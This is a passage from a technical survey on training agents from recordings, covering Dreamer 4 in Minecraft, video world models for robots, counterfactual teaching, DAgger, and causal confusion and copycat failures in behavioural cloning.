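### Diamonds from recordings alone

Five years later, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this for the video game Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, was the first to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, without playing the game. An experienced human starting with an empty inventory needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. The player first has to chop wood, make tools, dig for stone and smelt iron.

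The data came from OpenAI, which had collected 2,541 hours of play by contractors. It contains the video from each player's screen, every mouse and keyboard action, and notes of events such as picking up an item. Training had three stages:

1. A network learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. The same network learned to predict the players' actions during a given task, which is behavioural cloning, and to predict when the task had succeeded, which served as the reward.
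3. The policy practised inside the network. Each run started from a recorded moment. The policy then chose the actions, and the network predicted the frames and rewards that followed.

For each simulated action, the program used the rest of the run to estimate the total reward, then compared this estimate with the total it had predicted at that point. It made the action more likely if the estimate was at least as high as the prediction, and less likely if it was lower. A penalty kept the policy close to the cloned one, and so to the kind of behaviour in the recordings.

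Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, for an hour in each of 1,000 new worlds. They gave it a fixed list of sub-tasks that led from chopping wood to mining diamonds. The table gives the percentage of games in which each agent obtained each item:

| Item | Dreamer 4 | Dreamer 4 before practice | Cloning from Gemma 3 | Cloning from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
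| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
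| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two Dreamer 4 columns isolate the effect of practice. Practice made no difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 17% to 29% and cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only seven of the 1,000 games, though none of the other agents found any.

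Learning to predict video also helped before any practice took place. Agents cloned from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of games. Starting from the video-predicting network raised that to 17%, while starting from Gemma 3, a general model pretrained on far more text and images, raised it to 11%.

Dreamer 4 is harder to compare with VPT, OpenAI's earlier agent. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained a network to guess which action had led from one frame to the next, used it to label videos from the internet, and then trained an agent to imitate the players in them. VPT learned from 270,000 hours of such video, about a hundred times as much as Dreamer 4 used. But VPT, unlike Dreamer 4, received no list of sub-tasks. When Hafner and colleagues trained an agent to imitate the contractors without such a list, it made a wooden pickaxe in 34% of games, compared with 87% with the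 list, and never made an iron one. The list therefore accounts for much of Dreamer 4's lead.

The experiments with missing action labels bear more directly on learning the effects of actions. The network trained on all 2,541 hours of video, but the researchers withheld most of the actions. They measured how closely its predictions matched real video, on a scale from 0% for a network trained without actions to 100% for one trained with all of them. With 10 hours of actions, it scored 53% on one standard measure of image similarity and 75% on another. With 100 hours, it scored 85% and 100%. A network can learn what can happen next from video without actions, and a small number of labelled hours is enough for it to learn which actions lead to which outcomes.

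This knowledge also carried over to new surroundings. In another test, the network received actions only for the Overworld, the game's ordinary landscape of forests and oceans. It saw the game's other two regions, which look completely different, only in unlabelled video. In those regions, it still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a full set of actions would have given.

### What a player's screen leaves out

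Dreamer 4's success is consistent with the proof about the box games, because a Minecraft player has little information that the network lacks. The recorded video shows what the player saw. Players know the rules of the game, but the rules are the same in every world, so this knowledge does not vary with anything the network has to predict. Players' plans do vary, but they change the world only through keys and mouse movements, which the network receives. Players usually do not know where the diamonds are in a new world and have to dig to find them, so much of the data resembles a record of experiments.

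The main exception is memory. The network's input covers only the last 9.6 seconds, while players remember much more. A player who saw iron behind a hill two minutes ago may turn round and walk back to it. The recording then shows iron after the turn, but the network's input no longer includes the earlier sighting. A policy that practised in this simulator could learn to expect iron whenever it turned round. Hafner and colleagues name the short memory as a main weakness of the simulator, but they did not measure whether it causes this error.

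The researchers took two steps to keep the simulator from predicting success too often. First, the network's video predictions depend on the actions but not on the task. Players who were working towards a pickaxe often got one, so a simulator that received the task as input could predict success whatever the policy did. Second, half of the training sequences showed a player completing a task, so the researchers left these out when training the video predictions in the later stages.

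When a human player placed a few blocks in Oasis, a rival simulator of the game, large structures that the player had never built soon appeared. Hafner and colleagues call this "autocompletion" and attribute it to Oasis modeling the game's mechanics poorly. Self-delusion in a simulator would look the same. People who place several blocks in a row are usually building something, so a model that treats the blocks as evidence of a plan will predict the finished building. The player could complete 5 of 16 tasks in the large version of Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4's simulator.

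### Video models for robots

A simulator trained on recordings would be especially valuable for robots, because real trials are slow and can break things. Researchers who argue for such simulators usually assume that a model can learn the effects of actions from recordings. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), for example, assumes "standard identifiability conditions", under which a video model's prediction for an action equals the result of choosing that action. These conditions exclude hidden confounders.

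Even without a confounder, a model can learn to ignore the action. *AnyGoal* (2026) explains why. In records of an agent with policy π, the next situation follows the current one with probability

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

where T gives the true effects of each action and the sum runs over all actions. If the agent nearly always does the same thing in a given situation, a network can fit the records by learning T^π and disregarding a. Should a policy then command something else, the video would still show the usual behaviour.

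*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models trained on expert demonstrations for such failures. Across 50 tasks, it compared each generated video with the result of running the same actions in a conventional physics simulator. Some actions came from the experts, while others were slightly altered, borrowed from a different starting position, chosen by a trained policy or sampled from the robot's full range of actions. All six models did worse on these other actions. The error in the path of the robot's grippers, which combines position and rotation, grew by the equivalent of 1.0 to 3.5 cm, and the share of visibly broken videos rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Some of the failed videos looked realistic but showed movements the robot had not been commanded to make.

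Training on a wider range of actions reduced the overall error by 19% for two of the models and by 48% for another. Chen and colleagues also built their own model, which is trained on pairs of runs with the same starting observation but different actions. Training minimises ‖Δ̂ − Δ‖², where Δ is the difference between the two real videos and Δ̂ is the difference between the two predicted ones. If both runs also start from the same underlying state, including whatever the observation doesn't show, only the actions can explain the difference. Robot policies trained in this model succeeded more often than those trained in one built from expert data, both in simulation and in four tasks with real robots.

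These gains came from combining expert records with a physics simulator, which supplied the additional actions and their true results, so the new training data was a record of experiments. *CAER* (2026) tries to get more from the existing data by giving extra weight in training to the parts of a video where the prediction changes when the action is removed. This could help a network that ignores actions. But if a hidden confounder has led the network to link an action with something the action does not cause, the same rule would give extra weight to the false link.

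Short memory is also a problem in *HaWMPO* (2026), which trains a robot policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model whose weights stay fixed. At each step, the video model receives the robot's actions, one reference image and the four most recent frames. If the people who operated the robot in the recordings remembered something from earlier, or saw the table from an angle the cameras did not cover, the model would lack information that had guided their actions.

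Practice in such simulators can nevertheless carry over to real robots. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that policies trained by imitation on simulator-generated data alone performed about as well as policies trained on real demonstrations. In several tasks, policies that did well in the simulator also tended to do well in reality. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) uses the same kind of correlation to judge whether a simulator responds properly to actions, but measuring it requires running the policies on a real robot. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise concludes that testing a policy trained in a simulator still requires real interaction or recordings held out from training. If the recordings come from an expert, only real interaction can expose a hidden confounder.

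## The case for training a model on its own actions

If only real interaction can expose a hidden confounder, the direct remedy is to let the model act during training. In the one-prize game, about half of the model's own games will end with a frog, so it will learn to predict a 1/2 chance of a prize after its own pick.

A broader case for learning from experience has little to do with hidden confounders. In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton announced an "era of experience", in which agents learn mainly from what happens when they act rather than from human data. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. It argues that an agent that only copies demonstrations depends on data that is expensive to collect and covers few situations, and never finds out what its own choices would have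 led to. Trial and error made AlphaGo a superhuman Go player, but it is harder to use when success is unclear. Go has clear rules and a clear winner, while a website may accept a form without showing whether the agent filled it in correctly.

That argument is about how far a model can get by copying people. It doesn't show that a model fails to learn the effects of its actions from fixed data, or that it would learn them by training on its own actions. Ortega and colleagues prove the second point for their method, counterfactual teaching.

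### How counterfactual teaching works

Ortega and colleagues train a network with memory as follows:

1. The training program draws a task at random, such as a set of slot machines with a hidden best arm θ. It tells the expert what θ is, but not the model.
2. The model reads the history so far and gives a probability to each action that the expert might take next.
3. The program draws the model's own action a from these probabilities and adds it to the history.
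4. The expert names the action ā that it would have taken at this point. The model's loss is −log P(ā | history), which is small if the model thought ā likely. The program then discards ā, which never enters the history.
5. The task responds to a with an observation o. The model has to predict this as well, with a loss of −log P(o | history, a), and the program adds o to the history.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the end of the game. The program adjusts the network to reduce the losses and draws a new task.

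The teaching in step 4 is "counterfactual" because the loss depends on what the expert would have done, regardless of what the model did, while in step 5 it is "factual" because the observation actually occurred.

The program adjusts the network using gradients, which measure how each weight affects the loss. It must block gradients from passing back through the draw in step 3. Otherwise, training could reduce later losses by steering the model towards actions that make the rest of the game easy to predict. With the gradients blocked, each past action is a fixed part of the history.

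The proof that this works looks at how often training produces a given history together with a given θ:

P(θ, history) = P(θ) × Π P(a | earlier history) × P(o | θ, earlier history, a)

The middle factor is the model's probability of choosing a. The model has no access to θ, so this factor is the same for every θ and cancels, as it does in records of an uninformed experimenter. This leaves the beliefs of someone who treats past actions as interventions. The loss in step 4 is lowest when the model's probabilities match the expert's answers averaged over all games with the same history. A sufficiently flexible, fully trained network therefore learns the interventional policy.

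The gambling task with five machines shows the difference in numbers. Take 2,000 of the expert's recorded games that start with a pull of arm 3, and 2,000 training games in which an uninformed model starts with the same pull:

| | Expert's records | Model's own games |
|---|---|---|
| Games that start with arm 3 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Arm 3 is the best arm | 1,200 | 400 |
| First pull pays nothing | 900 | 1,300 |
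| First pull pays nothing and arm 3 is the best | 300 | 100 |
| First pull pays nothing and the expert's next choice is arm 3 | 240 | 180 |

After a failed first pull, the expert chooses arm 3 next in 27% of the recorded games (240 of 900) but in only 14% of the model's own games (180 of 1,300). These match the probabilities calculated earlier with the formulas for conditioning and intervening. The expert follows the same rule in both sets of games, and only the source of the first pull differs.

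Conversation is harder to handle than slot machines because the same word can be an action, if the chatbot produces it, or an observation, if the user does. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating these as two different symbols, which the model has to learn separately. Three items with two possible values each can form 8 different histories if the source of each item is ignored, and 64 if it is recorded.

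The method needs an expert who knows the hidden variable and can answer at every step of every training game, including in positions that only a beginner would reach. This is easy to arrange when the expert is a program in a simulated world, but much harder when the expert is a doctor or a driver.

### What it shares with DAgger

DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell introduced in 2010, starts with a model trained to imitate an expert and lets it act. The expert then labels each situation the model encountered with the right action, and the model trains again on both the old and new examples. The cycle repeats several times.

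DAgger was designed to deal with distribution shift. If a student model trained to imitate careful drivers drifts towards the kerb, it sees views that are missing from their recordings, and small errors there lead to larger ones. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger helps less with this problem as the student's predictions of the expert become exact. But in their setting, when a variable is hidden from the student, the student still needs the expert's live answers, however powerful it is and however many demonstrations it has.

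If the learner can see its own history, though, counterfactual teaching and DAgger do nearly the same thing, because both pair the expert's answers with histories of uninformed actions. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) notes that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to Forward, a related method from Ross and Bagnell, when Forward uses the same logarithmic loss. Unlike counterfactual teaching, DAgger keeps the original demonstrations in its training data. The actions in those demonstrations reveal the hidden variable, so the learner's own trajectories have to outnumber them before it mostly learns not to treat its own actions as evidence about that variable.

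### What early mistakes cost

An uninformed learner will make mistakes at first. Swamy and colleagues ask whether it can still match the expert in the long run when the hidden variable stays fixed and the learner can eventually work out what it needs to know from the history. They compare "on-policy" methods, which train on the learner's own trajectories, with "off-policy" methods, which train only on the expert's.

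Let G be the gap between the expert's average reward per step and the learner's, as the number of steps grows without limit. Swamy and colleagues prove that

- for on-policy methods such as DAgger, G ≤ H × ε
- for off-policy methods such as behavioural cloning, G ≤ Σ (ε_t + δ_t)

In the first bound, ε is the long-run difference between the learner's choices and the expert's, measured on the learner's own trajectories. H is the largest loss that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. In the second bound, ε_t is the difference at step t, measured on the expert's trajectories, and δ_t is the part of the hidden information that cannot be inferred from the history by that step. The sum is over all steps.

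The on-policy bound therefore averages errors, so early mistakes matter less over time, while the off-policy bound adds them up. Suppose that the error at step t is 1/(t + 1), which shrinks towards zero. Over 1,000 steps, the average error is less than 0.01, but the sum is about 6.5 and keeps growing with more steps. Rewards in this theory lie between −1 and 1, so G can never exceed 2, and an upper limit of 6.5 adds no further guarantee.

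The sum appears because the expert's trajectories don't show how the learner would fare after a mistake. The proof therefore has to cover the worst case, in which one mistake ruins the rest of the run.

A third bound applies to methods that don't need to query an expert, such as GAIL. It limits G to the long-run difference between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. These methods also tolerate early mistakes, but they still require the learner to act during training.

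A weak guarantee does not prove that cloning fails, so Swamy and colleagues add an example in which it does. A learner walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). After a fall, it earns nothing for the rest of the run. The chance that it is still on the path after T steps is 1/(T + 1), or about 0.1% after 1,000 steps. Its error on the expert's trajectories goes to zero, but it ends up losing nearly all of the reward. (The published calculation adds up the risks as if the learner could fall more than once, and so gives a gap that grows without limit. The true gap levels off at the expert's full reward.)

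### Whether interaction is necessary

A model latches when it keeps repeating an early action because it treats having taken that action as evidence that the action was right. Swamy and colleagues conclude that online interaction is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent latching and growing errors, and they use this to cast doubt on several offline remedies for latching.

"Sufficient" is correct under three assumptions: the history must eventually reveal the hidden variable, some policy open to the learner must eventually match the expert, and mistakes must be recoverable. "Necessary" is a stronger claim than the proof supports. The cliff example shows that, for at least one task and one learner, a small error on the expert's trajectories does not lead to a small loss, but it doesn't show that every offline method fails. The example also has no hidden variable, so it isn't evidence about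 latching that comes from one.

The result is therefore compatible with the offline theorem of Vuorio and colleagues, whose method does not try to match the expert's next action given the expert's history. Their method needs stronger assumptions about the data but no online training.

Swamy and colleagues' own version of the gambling task supports the same point. The learner they call on-policy never trained on its pulls. They gave it the true probabilities and had it leave its own pulls out of the evidence, which was enough for it to match the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. Like any learner, it had to act to see results, but a learner that already knows how each hidden value affects those results can interpret them correctly from the first pull.

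### When more history makes cloning worse

A learner that lacks some of the expert's information needs its history to work out what is hidden, but that history also contains its own past actions, which it can misread. Swamy and colleagues list reports from self-driving research of latching, in which systems trained by behavioral cloning repeated their last steering, braking or acceleration.

Swamy and colleagues tested this with two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert received the target speed from the start. In HalfCheetah, the learner received only a signal of whether it was running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, the simulator hid the target speed from the learner for the first 200 of 1,000 steps, then revealed it. They trained cloned models and DAgger models, each with and without the last five situations and the four actions between them as input.

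Adding this history sharply lowered the average reward of the cloned models in both tasks, but not that of the DAgger models. After enough training, the DAgger models with history also predicted the expert's actions on their own trajectories better than the DAgger models without it.

The cloned models had 25 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each. In HalfCheetah, DAgger started with the same 25 and added 20 of the learner's own trajectories in each of nine rounds, all labeled with the expert's actions. By the end, 180 of its 205 trajectories came from the learner. In Ant, it added 25 per round, or 225 over the nine rounds. Both methods trained for about the same number of training steps, but DAgger had eight to ten times as many trajectories.

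This makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from self-delusion, especially since Vuorio and colleagues found no such difference in HalfCheetah without random signals. In Ant, nothing about the target is hidden for the last 800 steps. A cloned network might also repeat its last action because a running robot's consecutive movements are similar, so copying the last one is an easy way to predict the expert's next.

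### A padlock that the model cannot open

Douglas and colleagues measured self-delusion directly, using a game in which a player tries to open a padlock by flipping one of its 15 switches per turn. The padlock opens when all the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they need at most 15 flips.

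A small transformer trained on these records can learn the ten fixed digits but not the other five. It also learns that the lock opens once an expert has set the last switches. When the model plays, it predicts that its own flips will have the same effect.

On a smaller lock with only three unknown digits, a player who starts from 000 and flips the three switches in turn tries 000, 100, 110 and 111. If the first three combinations fail, five remain, so the last flip has a 1 in 5 chance of opening the lock, but the cloned model wrongly predicts success with near certainty.

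Douglas and colleagues had the trained model play, labelled each game as a success or a failure, and trained the model further on these games. They measured delusion by comparing the model's probability that the lock would open with the correct probability, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If m is the model's probability for each outcome and p is the correct one, this is

D = Σ m × ln(m / p)

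The score is zero when the model's predicted chance of success equals the true chance. A model that was certain of success would score 1.386 if the true chance were 25%, and about 0.177 if it were 84%.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert records only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert records, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not given | 0.05% |

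The model's predictions about its own actions became far more accurate, but it hardly opened more locks. The percentages fit 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games. If that is how many games there were, chance alone could easily explain the difference. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict the effects of its own actions, but it leaves open whether better predictions lead to better play. The low success rate is unsurprising because correct beliefs about five unknown digits don't reveal the digits. Such beliefs should help a player search more systematically, but this model gained little from them.

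The last row shows how much the expert records contributed, since a model trained on random play for as many steps as the other two stages combined opened almost no locks. Douglas and colleagues argue that a model can learn the structure of a task from demonstrations, which takes a lot of data, and then lose its delusion with little further training. Their experiment supports the order of the two stages better than it supports the claim that the second needs little training, because the second stage took 2,000 training steps, as many as the first. At 1,024 games per step, the model went through about two million games in that stage, counting repeats.

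Unlike counterfactual teaching, this remedy needs no expert during the second stage, and nobody has to tell the model the code. The accompanying proof only requires the environment to draw a new value for the hidden variable, let the model act without knowing it, and show the result. The proof would also work with games played by another player who didn't know the hidden variable, but the model's own games have the practical advantage of covering the positions it gets into.

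Without an expert, the model needs another signal of which actions are good. Douglas and colleagues put a marker for success or failure at the start of each game and gave the model the success marker when it played. This can cause a different kind of error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, where the model chooses a move as if a less capable player will make its later moves.

### Language agents that try the alternatives

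Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to train language agents on the results of actions without a reward or an expert who answers questions. At each step of an expert demonstration, a program tries several other actions and records what happens. In one example, an agent booking a flight enters an invalid date and gets an error message, which no successful demonstration would contain.

They use these results in two ways. In the first, "implicit world modelling", the language model learns to predict the next situation s′ from the current situation s and the action a, with the loss −log P(s′ | s, a). The same network then learns to copy the expert as usual. It never uses its predictions to plan, so any benefit has to come from what it learned from predicting.

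In "self-reflection", the model compares the result of the expert's action with the results of the alternatives and explains why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action, given only the situation. For example, if a customer wants a shirt for under $20, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt is the right colour but over budget, while a $15 blue one is within budget.

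Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the table gives the range across them. The figures are success rates, except for SearchQA, where they measure how closely the answers match the correct ones. The gains are in percentage points over behavioural cloning.

| Environment | Expert steps | Alternatives per step | Cloning | Gain from world modelling | Gain from self-reflection |
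|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21,031 | 8 | 78–81% | 4.7–5.5 | 3.9–7.8 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 14,506 | 3 | 52–55% | 2.3–5.5 | 3.9–13.3 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 1,395 | all | 17–19% | 5.5–8.9 | 12.8–15.0 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 1,264 | 10 | 16–27% | 2.6–4.0 | 4.0–8.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 5,239 | 5 | 24–36% | 1.8–4.9 | 4.4–5.8 |
| SearchQA (research questions) | 7,691 | 30 | 38–41 | 0.9–3.3 | 0.6–2.1 |
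| WebShop (online shopping) | 15,464 | about 7 | 42–52% | 4.6–18.4 | 10.6–10.9 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 7,044 | 5 | 4–6% | 2.4–3.6 | 1.2–3.6 |

The number of alternatives applies to world modelling. Self-reflection mostly used two to five alternatives and worked best with two to four, because larger sets sometimes included actions as good as the expert's.

World modelling and self-reflection both beat cloning in every environment tested, with the same number of training steps. World modelling did best where the environment responds predictably, and self-reflection did best where the agent has to satisfy several constraints at once, as in planning a trip. Both methods also needed fewer demonstrations, beating cloning trained on the full set with an eighth of the demonstrations on WebShop and half on ALFWorld.

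The observed results seem to matter more than the explanations. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote explanations of the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, and training on those explanations lowered its success rate from 47% to 25% on WebShop and from 81% to 74% on ALFWorld. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to invented facts in the explanations.

"Own actions" describes some of this data only loosely. For world modelling, the program chose the alternative actions at random in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and tried every valid action in TravelPlanner. This does not affect whether the data shows the effects of actions, because random choices do not depend on hidden knowledge either.

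More importantly, each alternative branches off from a point that the expert reached, so the earlier history is still the expert's. In the gambling task, this is like watching an expert pull arm 3 ten times and then trying arm 5. The model would correctly learn how often arm 5 pays after an expert has favoured arm 3, but it could still treat its own ten pulls of arm 3 as evidence that arm 3 is best. Counterfactual teaching avoids this because the model chose every action in the history. Zhang and colleagues did not test for self-delusion, and their gains could come entirely from better knowledge of how websites and tools respond.

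Collecting the data took many more actions than the demonstrations contain. ALFWorld's 21,031 expert steps grew to 189,279 examples, and TravelPlanner's 1,395 to more than 70,000. No experiment needed more than eight high-end graphics processors for training, but the environment has to allow a return to the same point after each attempt. The program could click "Buy Now" in the simulated shop and learn from the confirmation page, whereas on a real website someone would have to pay for the order.

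In three environments with a reliable reward, Zhang and colleagues followed up with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. These are the success rates of the 8-billion-parameter model in two of them:

| Starting point | WebShop, before | WebShop, after | ALFWorld, before | ALFWorld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.8% | 25.0% | 83.6% |
| Cloning | 47.3% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 93.8% |
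| World modelling | 58.6% | 91.4% | 85.9% | 97.7% |
| Self-reflection | 58.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 98.5% |

Reinforcement learning added more than either reward-free method. On WebShop, however, it achieved almost nothing without demonstrations to start from, because a model that rarely succeeds has few successes to learn from. Random play similarly failed to open the padlock.

### Correcting a model's own reasoning

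The same shortage of successes affects language models learning to solve hard mathematics problems. If every attempt at a problem fails, ordinary reinforcement learning has no successful attempt to reinforce. If some succeed, it penalises every step in the failed attempts, including the correct ones.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, make more use of failed attempts by having the model correct them. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, receives its own failed attempt and a reference solution, looks for the first wrong step, and writes a single replacement. The replacement is usually under 200 tokens, while the attempts average nearly 7,000. The model then trains on its own steps up to the mistake, followed by the replacement, before going on to reinforcement learning.

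To check whether the corrections help, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, and let it continue 32 times from different points. The model reached at least one correct answer on 29 problems when it continued from the original mistake, on 31 when it restarted just before the mistake, and on 80 with the correction in place. When it had to write its corrections without the reference solution, it solved 47, so much of the benefit came from the outside knowledge in the solutions.

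The arrangement resembles DAgger, as Yang and colleagues note, with the same model as both learner and expert. The learner reaches a situation by its own actions, and a better-informed version of the model supplies the next step. They call this replacement step an "intervention", meaning a correction, not the "do" of causal inference. A mathematics problem normally states everything needed to solve it, so the experiment is more about situations that expert solutions never cover than about hidden confounders.

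The final training set contained corrections for only 1,076 problems, but finding those problems took a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 problems and kept only those the model failed in all of 64 or 128 attempts, which would be about seven million attempts in total if they ran every one. They then continued each corrected attempt 32 times and dropped the corrections that never led to a right answer, which left about a quarter of the problems.

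On 40 questions from IMO-AnswerBench, a test at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the model's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so the corrections account for only a small part of this gain. They made more difference on some other tests. The average score across all four tests was 25.1 for the original model, 32.0 after reinforcement learning alone and 34.9 with the corrections first. The published averages show a wider lead because they also include the training problems.

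Training on the reference solutions before reinforcement learning did worse than reinforcement learning alone on all four tests. On IMO-AnswerBench, the model ended at 11.6%, the same score it started with. The solutions were correct but unlike anything the model would have written, and Yang and colleagues found that copying them made its later attempts more erratic. Training on the corrections was much less disruptive, because the model had written almost all of the text around them.

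## When the expert's hidden knowledge causes failure

Cloned driving models often get worse when they receive more of their own history as input, and researchers disagree about why. Swamy and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, a driving model from 2018, as a case in which the learner lacks information that the expert had. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) cites the same model to show that a learner can see everything it needs and still rely on the wrong part of it. Engineers whose cars keep repeating old steering commands could collect more recordings, hide some of the inputs or let the cars train on their own driving, but which of these would help depends on the cause.

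### Three failures that look alike

A clone can predict the expert's recorded actions almost perfectly and still fail when it acts, for at least three reasons:

| | Distribution shift | Misleading visible feature | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The model reaches situations that the expert never did | The model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it | The model treats its own actions as evidence of what the expert knew |
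| Example | A car drifts towards the kerb | A car brakes only when its brake light is on | A car takes its own speed as a sign that there is no ice |
| More expert records | Help | Sometimes help | Do not help ordinary cloning |
| A larger model | Helps if the smaller one could not represent the expert | Does not help | Does not help |
| Noise in the expert's actions | Helps, by showing how the expert recovers | Should help, by weakening the link between one action and the next | Helps, by making the expert's choices weaker evidence |

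Noise is most useful if the model still learns to predict what the expert intended. If something jolts the steering wheel, for example, the expert's correction shows how to get back on course.

Vuorio and colleagues stress that distribution shift is a different problem from theirs, because it comes from the limited range of the expert's actions and occurs even if nothing is hidden. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces the shift to the influence of a model's actions on its later inputs. Its proposed corrections work without an expert to answer questions, but they require that the expert's records cover the learner's situations reasonably well and that the expert could undo a mistake in one step.

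### Braking because the brake light is on

De Haan and colleagues describe a model that learns to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers who are braking at one moment are usually still braking at the next, so the light predicts the expert's action very well. The model learns to brake only when the light is on, so it fails when it has to drive. An identical model trained with the dashboard covered learns to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

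Adding the expert's previous action to the input produced the same failure in two control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, this action appeared as a digit in the corner of the screen. Models trained to imitate the expert without this addition earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while models trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the model trained with the digit predicted held-out demonstrations better than the model trained without it, but played worse.

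A study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, whose results de Haan and colleagues reprint, found the same pattern. A model given the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it, but when driving, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

The records in the Atari games contain enough information to learn the right policy, but not to identify it. With n visible features, any of 2^n sets of features might determine the expert's choices. De Haan and colleagues trained one network on the records while randomly switching features off, so that it learned a policy for every set. They then ran some of these policies and used the total rewards to choose which features to keep. Only this last step required interaction, and it took tens of attempts in the control tasks, compared with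 about 1,500 for GAIL in one of them.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses control over the starting state to find and hide features that don't influence the expert. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this method never hides a feature that does influence the expert. The method needs neither rewards nor an expert who answers questions.

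### Copying the previous action

Even without a brake light, a model can find out what the expert did last. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver who waits at a red light and then sets off. Two consecutive camera images are enough to show whether the driver was braking. A rule that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the driver sets off, so it scores almost perfectly on the records, but a car that follows it never moves.

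Wen and colleagues expect this "copycat problem" when an expert's successive actions are similar and the observation history reveals the previous action. They cloned experts for six simulated robots, giving each clone two successive observations. They then used another network to predict each action from the previous nine. For all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The prediction error for the clone was about a fifth of the expert's for one walking robot and about a fortieth for a humanoid. Clones with more predictable actions also tended to receive less reward, and some clones controlling the simulated cheetah never started to move.

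Their remedy works offline. One network summarises the observations, a second predicts the expert's next action from the summary, and a third predicts the previous action from it. The summarising network is trained to make the second network's predictions more accurate and the third's less accurate. The third network also receives the next action as input, so the summary can keep any information the two actions share.

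On the one-legged Hopper, this change alone raised the model's prediction error on the expert's records to more than ten times that of ordinary cloning, but it also raised the reward from 293 to 683. The full method, which also limits how much information the summary can hold, reached 1,086. DAgger reached 1,120 after querying the expert 1,000 times. On the walking robot, the rewards were 592 for ordinary cloning, 1,296 for the full method and 2,170 for DAgger.

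Swamy and colleagues raise doubts about offline remedies for learners that lack information. In these robot tasks, however, the learner can largely infer the speeds missing from a single observation by comparing successive positions, so it mostly has to pick the right evidence from what it already sees.

### A test for the cause

DAgger can help with all three failures, so a performance gap between it and cloning isn't enough to tell which of them caused it. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives both methods the same number of expert labels, which isolates the benefit of covering the situations the learner encounters. It treats situations that look the same to the learner but require different actions as a separate problem.

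A more direct test changes one thing at a time:

1. Check the model's predictions on held-out expert records. If they are poor, it has not yet learned to imitate, and none of the three explanations is needed.
2. Let the model act. Compare what follows its actions with what followed the same actions in the expert's records, after the same visible history. A difference points to a hidden confounder, because without one the environment would respond to both in the same way.
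3. Show the model's own runs to an expert who has the usual private information, and ask what to do next. If the answers differ on average from the actions recorded after the same visible history, something hidden influences the expert. This also detects private information that has no effect on the environment's response, such as a driver's destination.
4. Change one visible feature, such as the brake light, and leave everything else alone. If the model's action changes but the expert's does not, the feature is misleading the model.
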